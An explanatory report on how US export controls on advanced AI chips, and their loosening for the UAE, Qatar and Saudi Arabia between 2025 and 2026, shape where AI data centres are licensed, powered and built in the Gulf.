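# How Relaxed Chip Export Controls Affect Investment in AI Data Centres, in the Gulf and Worldwide

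## Why export controls on AI chips affect where data centres are built

Through export controls on AI chips, the United States government decides who outside the country may receive the processors that train and run advanced AI. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these processors, so a country that wants to host a large AI data centre usually needs US approval. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, tightened them in several steps between 2022 and January 2025. Since May 2025 it has loosened them for some buyers, especially in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose governments hope to make the Gulf a third centre of AI after the United States and China.

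### What a data centre needs

An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that carries out many multiplications at once. Neural networks mostly do multiplication, both when learning and when answering questions, and the largest models need many thousands of chips working together. An AI data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses these chips, with their servers, storage and network. The industry usually measures its size in megawatts of electrical power. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, or nearly three kilowatts of site capacity per chip.

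An AI data centre needs chips, power, capital and customers, which can come from different places. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that one party may own the building and another the chips, while others guard the premises or use the machines. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could have an Emirati landlord, an American operator and customers in India.

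Export controls directly restrict only the chips, but they also affect the rest of a data centre project, which is worth little without chips. A lender has little reason to finance a data hall that may stand empty, and a power plant built for that hall has no other obvious buyer for its electricity.

For years, the controls also covered shipping a chip but not using it over a network. This dates from a 2009 opinion by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Riyadh that could not import a chip could still rent one in Virginia. The controls therefore affected where data centres were built more than who used them. BIS narrowed this gap only in November 2026, when it began to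 require licences for chips going into data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

### How a licence works

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. To find out whether it needs one, an exporter looks up the item on the US control list and then checks the destination. The most powerful AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Licence requirements for AI chips depend on which group of countries the destination belongs to, while those for many other goods are listed by country and reason for control in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*. If a sale needs a licence, the exporter must apply for one unless the sale qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions.

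BIS estimates that the paperwork for each application takes about half an hour, but the decision can take months. Officials may start from a presumption of approval or denial, or judge each case on its merits, and they can attach strict conditions to an approval. For example, under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, a maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

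Country Group A:5 contains close US allies. Group D contains countries that concern the US government and is divided by type of concern: D:1 covers national security, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can belong to several groups. The UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5. Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were still in Group D in the August 2026 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list.

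All this might seem beside the point for a chip that never touches American soil. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a finished server can travel from Asia to the Gulf directly. American jurisdiction follows it through the *foreign direct product rule*, which has two parts:

- **The product.** The chip must be of a controlled type. It must also be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component, such as an essential production tool, is itself the product of American technology.
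- **The destination.** The chip must be bound for a place that the rule covers. Since January 2025 that has meant anywhere in the world.

Almost every factory that can make advanced chips uses American tools, so a GPU made in Taiwan normally meets the product test. The only practical way to avoid the test is to use a chip made without American technology at any stage, and no maker of leading chips can supply one in quantity.

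### How the Gulf came under licensing

The controls began in October 2022, when BIS restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. This was the first step in what *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes as a long effort to limit the compute available to companies headquartered in China. A middleman in a third country could still buy the chips and send them on, or a Chinese company could buy them through a subsidiary abroad.

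BIS addressed both with rules that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rules extended the licence requirement to destinations in groups D:1 and D:4, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this second requirement has applied ever since.

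Officials feared diversion, in which controlled chips are passed on to a forbidden user or country. The Gulf states trade heavily with China, and G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, reportedly had ties to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The controls covered the Gulf through a category called D:4. Officials had created this category because of concerns about missiles, not AI, but it now helped determine where Nvidia's customers could build data centres.

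Gulf buyers could still import chips with a licence, but every large order had to wait for a decision in Washington, and there was no published figure for how many chips a country could expect.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and set up a "three-tiered licensing framework" (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025).

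The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, had the easiest access. Companies from these countries could receive chips there under a licence exception once they had signed a certificate, and officials would presume approval of licence applications. For China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, officials would presume denial. All other countries, including the Gulf monarchies, were in a middle group, which had about 120 members by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). For these countries, officials would presume approval until the chips licensed reached a national cap, and refuse applications after that.

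BIS set the caps in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulation's allowances. Dividing them by the H100's score gives very round figures, so the drafters were evidently counting in H100s.

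| Allowance | TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Capped country whose government gave Washington security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national company, in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

An approved company's allowance did not count against the national cap of 50,000 chips, so a Gulf state could import more than that. But approval depended on an arrangement between the two governments. The company also had to meet American federal standards for data security and show that its supply chain no longer relied on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese makers.

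The rule's most direct limits on location were in its terms for American cloud companies. A company with a general authorisation could build in most of the world without applying for each shipment, and its chips did not count against national caps. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A company with a million identical chips could therefore place up to 250,000 in all those countries combined, including up to 70,000 in the UAE. Because the limits were percentages of the company's total, a company already at the 7% limit in the UAE could add seven chips there only if it added at least 93 elsewhere.

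Authorised companies also needed special permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured countries, although they could run finished models there for customers. A Gulf data centre could therefore have served customers across much of Asia, but would have needed that permission to train such models.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply and just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its statement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". BIS promised to formally repeal the rule and replace it.

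The repeal took 18 months, during which the rule remained in the regulations but BIS did not enforce it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the press release was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected this conclusion to have little effect, since the auditors cannot make BIS enforce anything. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026.

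### Why its end released no chips to the Gulf

The Diffusion Rule added to the 2023 licence requirement, which remained in place when BIS stopped enforcing the newer rule. According to a later BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, after May 2025 the bureau enforced the licence requirement for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they also belonged to one of two favoured groups, and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

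The licence requirement disappeared for Poland, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped and no earlier rule had covered, but it remained for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are all in D:4. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not change any licence requirements that dated from before 2025.

The Gulf even lost the published allowance that came with the Diffusion Rule, and the presumption that licences within it would be approved. There was again no published number, and G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, waited until November 2025 for licences for 35,000 Blackwell chips each.

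The repeal still mattered for what came later. A Blackwell chip scores more than twice as high as an H100, so 35,000 of them total well over a billion TPP, more than the basic cap for a whole country. If the caps had stayed in force, each licence would have needed a government agreement or a special company authorisation. But the Gulf had not yet reached the caps when the rule ended, and the requirement that was holding up its orders stayed in place.

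### When permission is the binding limit

After the rules change, a project must meet several requirements before it becomes a working data centre. It needs a licence for the chips or an exemption from needing one. The chipmaker must have stock and choose to send it there. The site needs a grid connection or its own power plant, with enough cooling to match. The project also needs finance to cover all of this before any income arrives. Finally, the chips must be running and somebody must be paying to use them. The order varies, since developers often buy land and arrange power long before they hold a licence, but a project can stall at any of these points.

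Relaxing an export control adds compute only where the control was the *binding limit*, the one constraint holding the project back. Suppose a finished site has 100 megawatts of power, room for about 35,000 Blackwell chips, and a licence for 10,000. The licence is the binding limit, and raising it to 35,000 can fill the building. Raising it again to 500,000 adds no compute until the site has more power. The larger licence may still add compute later if investors believe it will last, because the developer can then order turbines and transformers to supply that power.

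In mid-2025, licences seem to have been the binding limit for the Gulf's largest buyers. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and its purchases were held up in Washington. That argument is much weaker by July 2026, when BIS let the Emirati government and a list of approved companies buy without licences. Just Security points to other obstacles that a change in American regulation would not remove, including Iranian strikes on data centres in the region, slower construction, a shortage of skilled staff and some signs of weakening demand for the most advanced chips.

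## What the United States relaxed for the Gulf states, and on what terms

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the United States relaxed its controls on AI chip exports to the Gulf piecemeal. It signed a framework agreement with the UAE, issued some individual licences, wrote a regulation that covers only the UAE, and then agreed to license exports to Qatar. Only the regulation lets anyone in the Gulf buy the most advanced chips without a licence, and it applies to a short list of buyers.

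### The May 2025 framework and the first licences

The United States and the UAE signed their AI cooperation framework in the same month that BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The framework reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42 had sought that amount in talks with Washington. BIS's main documents on the subject, its July 2026 announcement and the rule published that month, refer to the framework but don't give a number of chips.

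If the reported figure is right, the UAE would have had permission to fill one of the world's largest data centre sites every year. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated in a January 2026 memo that a gigawatt of computing capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips to 100 megawatts, 500,000 chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts.

But the framework kept the licence requirement, so BIS still had to approve every shipment. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department reportedly gave that approval only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. BIS reportedly issued the first licences under the framework in October 2025, for American companies' projects in the UAE and not for G42.

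### 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised chip exports to G42 and Humain. Each could receive chips with computing power equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, then the company's most advanced product, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The Middle East Institute describes the same approval as "up to 35,000 Blackwell chips". The difference could matter to a buyer, because a limit on computing power would allow more than 35,000 chips of an older type but fewer of a newer, faster one.

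The approval covered about a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year. In a press release, Humain had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, and the approval covered about 6% of that number.

The approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute memo recommended publishing them, arguing that chipmakers and data centre operators needed to know the requirements before they could invest on a large scale. It also recommended a defined time between approval and delivery. Advanced chips are most valuable for the short period before the next generation arrives, so a company that waits a year for delivery loses part of that value.

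Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the memo, still considered the approvals an important precedent because they established a legal route for much larger exports to both countries. Less than eight months later, BIS replaced that route with a more generous one for the UAE's main buyers.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, the group of close US allies. The UAE was the first Arab country to join A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). BIS's stated reasons included the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its trade with and investment in the United States, and its own export control system.

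On its own, this move would have ended the licence requirement for almost every chip buyer in the UAE, since BIS no longer enforced it for countries in A:5. A private company in Germany, which is in A:5, could import Nvidia's best servers without applying for a US licence.

BIS did not want to extend that freedom to the whole of the UAE. Under the text in the Federal Register, chips going there still need a licence unless the *ultimate consignee* and all *end users* are on a new list of approved entities. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and an end user is a party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. Neither the seller, such as Nvidia, nor a freight company that handles the chips on the way has to be on the list.

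The list also determines who can use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets close allies receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licences. For data centres, STA mostly matters for security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
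| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None stated |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | Not applicable |

The entry for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and the government's contractors and grantees, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A contractor therefore needs a licence to import a server for a ministry's work, even though the ministry could import the same server without one. The restriction is significant because the state owns many of the UAE's largest companies.

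G42 and Core42, its subsidiary for cloud services and AI infrastructure, have separate entries on BIS's list of approved companies. They are the only Emirati commercial entities that BIS approved, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. The rule extends each American company's approval to its subsidiaries but has no such general provision for G42, so any G42 affiliate that is not on the list should probably not assume that it can buy chips freely.

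MGX is not on the list, so it still needs a licence for each purchase. BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the company to send semiconductors and servers to the UAE. That should help, but BIS did not promise to approve a specific number of chips or to decide by a specific date.

A company outside the list can also ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company the result within another five days. If BIS keeps to this timetable, the process would be much faster than the one G42 went through in 2025. American companies outside the original eight, such as Anthropic, can apply the same way.

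The rule sets no maximum number of chips, which is perhaps its most important feature. The reported 500,000 a year may still influence what the two governments expect of each other, since BIS describes the rule as consistent with the framework. But an approved company could buy twice as many without breaking the rule. Just Security concludes that state-backed companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments.

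The rule also does not limit the share of its computing power that an American company may place in the UAE. Under the Diffusion Rule, Microsoft could have put no more than 7% there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the new access will not compromise the building of data centres in the United States. However, the only mechanism it mentions for ensuring this is the UAE's promise of matching investment, which the Emirati government has reaffirmed, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

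An approved buyer gains far more from not having to wait for a licence decision or accept the conditions attached than from the saving in paperwork. BIS expects the whole rule, which also covers drones, satellites and much else, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year and save exporters $950.

### How far "licence-free" is true

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that the Emirati government and approved companies could now get advanced computing items "license-free", a term BIS also used in its own announcement. The term is accurate for the buyers on the list, but not for the UAE as a whole. BIS took the country out of D:4 "while preserving, by express reference, the same licence requirement", according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. An ordinary data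 centre company in Dubai that needed a licence in June 2026 still needed one in August.

When a project involves several companies, the need for a licence can depend on which of them receive the chips. Suppose G42 takes delivery of some servers and passes them on to an Emirati bank, which installs them in its own building. The bank is an end user and is not on the list of approved companies, so the shipment needs a licence. If G42 instead keeps the servers and rents time on them to the bank over a network, the bank never receives the chips. BIS has long taken the view that cloud computing is not an export, so G42 is presumably the only end user and the shipment needs no licence. If that reading is correct, a few approved companies can serve a large number of customers that are not on the list.

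Some customers can still trigger a licence requirement. Approval under the UAE rule does not override Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts particular uses and users of American technology. The November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies is in that part. It also covers companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and it applies when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide them with a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s:

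12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is a small fraction of a modern data centre's computing power. The 35,000 Blackwell chips that G42 was allowed to buy in 2025 have more than 90 times as much. The threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among connected buildings. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next.

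The control applies wherever the data centre is, and the UAE rule does not exempt approved entities from it. G42 and Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi can therefore import chips without a licence to serve most customers, but not to provide that much compute to a Chinese AI company. An operator that already had such a customer when the rule came out has 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

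BIS kept the requirement for everybody else in the UAE in different ways for the most powerful chips and slightly less powerful ones, which fall under different paragraphs of the regulations. It amended the regulation to name the UAE for the less powerful chips, but for the most powerful, Baker McKenzie observes, it only stated in the rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing an existing requirement. That was the worldwide requirement from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS repealed in November 2026.

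The repeal probably did not free the UAE's other buyers from needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents its new licence requirements as additions to "the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors", which by then included the one for unlisted buyers in the UAE. BIS would be unlikely to drop that requirement without mentioning it in a rule meant to tighten controls. Still, a company relying on the list after November would need to check the amended paragraph, not just the July announcement.

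### G42 has to become American or apply again

G42 and Core42 have the least secure position of the approved buyers. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a further notice. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for approval again.

The rule does not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets the condition as a requirement to have headquarters in the United States. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly gone further and promised that G42 will become a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". G42 could move its head office to the United States while its present owners kept control, but majority American ownership would require them to sell most of the company or bring in a great deal of new capital.

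It is also unclear whether G42 would keep its approval if it became American. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that it would. But the note attached to the list, which is part of the regulation, makes no exception for a company that has met the condition, and only a new notice from BIS can stop the expiry. G42 therefore seems to need BIS to act whether or not it becomes American. BIS might, for example, move it to the section of the list for American companies, where approvals have no expiry date and also cover STA.

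If the approval lapsed, G42 would go back to applying for licences, as Humain does now. It would presumably keep the chips it already had, because the approval covers exports and transfers, not ownership. It could also ask to rejoin the list, with the same 30-day limit for a decision.

The deadline makes G42's own purchases harder to plan than those of its American partners. A data centre takes around two years to build, and in December 2026 G42 could count on only four more months of buying without a licence. But G42 does not have to buy all the chips in the buildings it develops. It leads the design and construction of the large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where its American partners include OpenAI and Oracle. If either company receives the chips and is their only end user, the shipment does not depend on G42's approval, so the deadline does not affect it.

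### Qatar's 300,000 chips

Of the three main Gulf contenders, Qatar waited longest for a large allowance. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced an agreement to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028. The announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents.

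Up to 100,000 of the chips are for Qai, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000, or two thirds of the total, are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. In the UAE, the framework reportedly left four fifths of the chips for buyers other than G42.

The Commerce Department wrote that the 200,000 chips would go to data centres *operated* by American companies, whereas Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) says *owned*. The difference could affect who invests, because under the department's wording a Qatari fund could pay for a building and lease it to an American cloud company, and the chips inside would still count towards the larger allowance. The department negotiated the deal, so its wording should be the better guide.

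The agreement resembles the November 2025 approvals more than the UAE rule. The announcement did not mention moving Qatar out of Group D. The exports still need authorisation, which the Commerce Department has agreed to give. The department also attached security requirements covering physical and remote access to the chips, and "know your customer" checks, in which an operator must establish who its customers really are. BIS will monitor whether the companies comply.

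The announcement sets the allowance as a number of chips and does not mention their computing power. A chip released in 2028 will probably be much faster than a Blackwell but would count the same against the allowance. This gives Qatar's buyers a reason to wait for newer models, although they cannot wait beyond the end of 2028. Even if Qai bought only Blackwells, its 100,000 chips would have more than four times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a whole country.

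By the two estimates used above for the UAE, all 300,000 chips would need about 600 to 860 megawatts of capacity, and newer chips may each need more power. Qatar would need to have that capacity ready in little more than two years to use its full allowance.

### What Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain have

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE rule. In August 2026 it was still in Group D, and the November rule had replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the restored requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The last large Saudi authorisation on the public record is Humain's approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, so Humain may have received others since, but its plan for 600,000 chips is not evidence that it has permission to buy them.

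Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia will last, and expects Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek similar treatment. The Qatar deal gives this expectation some support, because Washington was willing to make another large commitment in the region within five months. But Washington kept the licence requirement in that deal, so Saudi Arabia may get a bigger allowance without getting a list of its own.

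Kuwait was also still in Group D in August 2026. Bahrain was in D:4 when the 2023 controls came in, and if the UAE was the first Arab country in A:5, Bahrain cannot have moved there before July 2026. Neither country is known to have a chip allowance like Qatar's, so buyers there have to apply for each licence without a published figure to rely on.

This applies to American companies too, because the UAE list covers only chips going to or within the UAE. Amazon, which has data centres in both the UAE and Bahrain, can send Nvidia servers to the UAE without a licence but needs a licence to send them to Bahrain, either directly or from the UAE.

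The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Country | Who can receive advanced AI chips | Largest known number | Until | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Approved entities without a licence; everyone else with one | No ceiling in the rule; the 2025 framework reportedly allowed 500,000 a year | 6 April 2027 for G42 and Core42; no expiry for the other approved entities | Controls on Chinese and other restricted users still apply |
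| Qatar | Qai and American operators, with authorisation | 300,000: 100,000 for Qai and 200,000 for American operators | End of 2028 | Physical security, remote access and customer checks |
| Saudi Arabia | Buyers with a licence, including Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain | No published date | Unpublished security and reporting requirements |
| Kuwait and Bahrain | Buyers with a licence | None known | Not applicable | Set in each licence |

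## From permitted chips to working data centres

By December 2026, buyers in the UAE and Qatar had permission to import far more AI chips than their data centres could hold. Buyers in Qatar can import up to 300,000 chips. Export deals usually specify a number of chips, while developers measure capacity in megawatts, so comparing the two requires converting them to the same unit.

### How many megawatts a chip needs

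A site's power demand is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the power per chip, including each chip's share of the cooling and networking:

Megawatts = chips × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000

A realistic figure is about 2 kilowatts per chip, based on OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The campus's developer designed the first two buildings for about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and slightly more than 200 megawatts. Each chip itself uses up to 1.2 kilowatts. Nvidia installs 72 chips in a rack with other processors and network switches, and the whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Cooling, the network between racks and electrical losses add perhaps a fifth, which brings the total to about 2 kilowatts.

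Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates that 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so this is equivalent to about 100,000 GB300s, a similar ratio of chips to power. Epoch AI may have started from a similar power figure, so the match is only weak confirmation.

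Other published figures for power per chip are higher. Just Security's 35,000 chips for 100 megawatts works out at 2.9 kilowatts each. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain plans around 27,000 chips with Nvidia and up to 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts each.

| Chips | At 2 kW each | At 2.9 kW each | At 3.1 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (G42's and Humain's approvals, each) | 70 MW | 100 MW | 110 MW |
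| 300,000 (Qatar through 2028) | 600 MW | 860 MW | 930 MW |
| 500,000 (reported UAE allowance for one year) | 1,000 MW | 1,430 MW | 1,560 MW |

Part of the difference comes from what developers count. Some count only *IT power*, the electricity that the servers and network use. Others count the whole site, or the full size of its grid connection, including a reserve. Suppose a newer chip's share of its rack's power is 1.9 kilowatts, cooling in a hot climate and other overheads add 30%, and the operator keeps 15% of the site's power in reserve. The site then needs 2.9 kilowatts per chip (1.9 × 1.3 ÷ 0.85).

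The chips differ too. Humain's order combines Blackwell Ultra chips with the next generation, Vera Rubin, which will arrive in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Each Rubin chip uses more power than a Blackwell Ultra chip. However, Humain's 84 megawatts is an upper limit, so the true power per chip may be lower. For a Gulf site that opens in 2027 or later, 2 kilowatts per chip is best treated as a minimum.

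### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest Gulf project is the campus in Abu Dhabi that the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as 5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, the full campus could power 2.5 million chips, equal to five years of the UAE's reported allowance.

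Only one gigawatt of the planned five-gigawatt campus has named partners. Khazna, G42's data centre company, is building this cluster, Stargate UAE, in five phases and announced it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The other four gigawatts had no announced customers in October 2025, when Maccioni reported for Reuters that G42 was still in "deep discussions" about them with other American hyperscalers.

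Khazna began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that 18 months later, in December 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished them and was starting commissioning, in which engineers test the power and cooling systems before the servers start working for customers. The buildings will provide 200 megawatts of computing capacity, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the whole campus. Khazna had promised delivery in 2026 and finished the buildings just within that year, but the chips were not yet running.

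The full gigawatt will be completed later than Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario had eight more buildings starting together in December 2025, but Khazna was only beginning to mobilise for the next phase a year later. If Khazna started all eight in early 2027 and built them as fast as the first two, it would finish in the second half of 2028.

Officials have also quoted 300 and 500 megawatts for the campus's first capacity, and Middle East AI News uses 250. The 300-megawatt figure may include a separate data centre in Ajman, an emirate north of Dubai, because MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reaches the same total by adding that centre's 100 megawatts to the campus's 200. The Ajman centre has 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each, according to S&P Global (2025), and Epoch AI found that the project was more than a year behind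 schedule. Khazna is now preparing to hand it over.

Chips have arrived even more slowly than buildings. Middle East AI News reports that, according to the UAE's ambassador in Washington, the first delivery under the May 2025 framework came in May 2026, a year after the agreement and six months after G42 received approval for 35,000 chips. A joint working group of the two governments had first met only in March. Just Security found that G42 had received only this first batch, whose size is unknown, before the July rule.

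G42's 35,000 chips would have filled between a third and a half of the two new buildings. The rest would have stood empty unless American partners brought in chips under their own licences. The July rule removed that problem for the approved buyers, so in this case relaxing the controls will probably add working capacity soon.

But the effect is much smaller than one would expect from the allowance. Under the reported limit of 500,000 chips a year, the UAE could have imported nearly 800,000 between May 2025 and December 2026. The campus's two buildings and Ajman together have enough power for about 150,000, at 2 kilowatts each.

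The later phases depend on decisions the UAE may not have made yet. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country because of the Iranian threat. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the schedule. Khazna's preparations for another phase suggest that some building on the original site will continue.

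Power could also become a problem. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full 5-gigawatt campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. By the same estimate, the first 200 megawatts would add only about 1%, so power need not delay them. For the full campus, the UAE would have to plan its power stations and grid around the project.

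### Microsoft in the UAE

Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE, according to Latitude Media. Unlike Stargate UAE, it had a sizeable number of chips in the country before 2026. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and was using them to run AI models for customers. It also had licences to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

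A GB300 is many times as fast as an A100. If Microsoft compared the chips by raw speed, as the export rules do, the second number represents fewer than 10,000 licensed GB300s, which would need less than 20 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each.

Microsoft has not needed a licence for its own UAE data centres since July, so its purchases there now depend mostly on how many chips it can get and where else it wants to put them. Latitude Media described the wider programme as still under construction in spring 2026.

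### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Humain already has some chips in use. It received at least some Blackwells in December 2025, a month after its approval, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them, according to Just Security. By September 2026, chips from Nvidia's rival AMD were also serving customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain, AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 and up to one gigawatt by 2030.

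The 84-megawatt programme with Nvidia should come next. Hancock reports that it starts in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments only from mid-2027. It is small compared with Humain's earlier plan for 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would need 1.2 gigawatts even at 2 kilowatts per chip.

Humain's large new sites are further behind:

- **Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast.** Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). They expect to bring it into service in 2028, as the Chinese news site Sina's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作，启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026) reports.
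- **Al-Saad, in Riyadh.** Humain was still seeking a builder for this 100-megawatt data centre in October 2026. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion, with an option to double the capacity.
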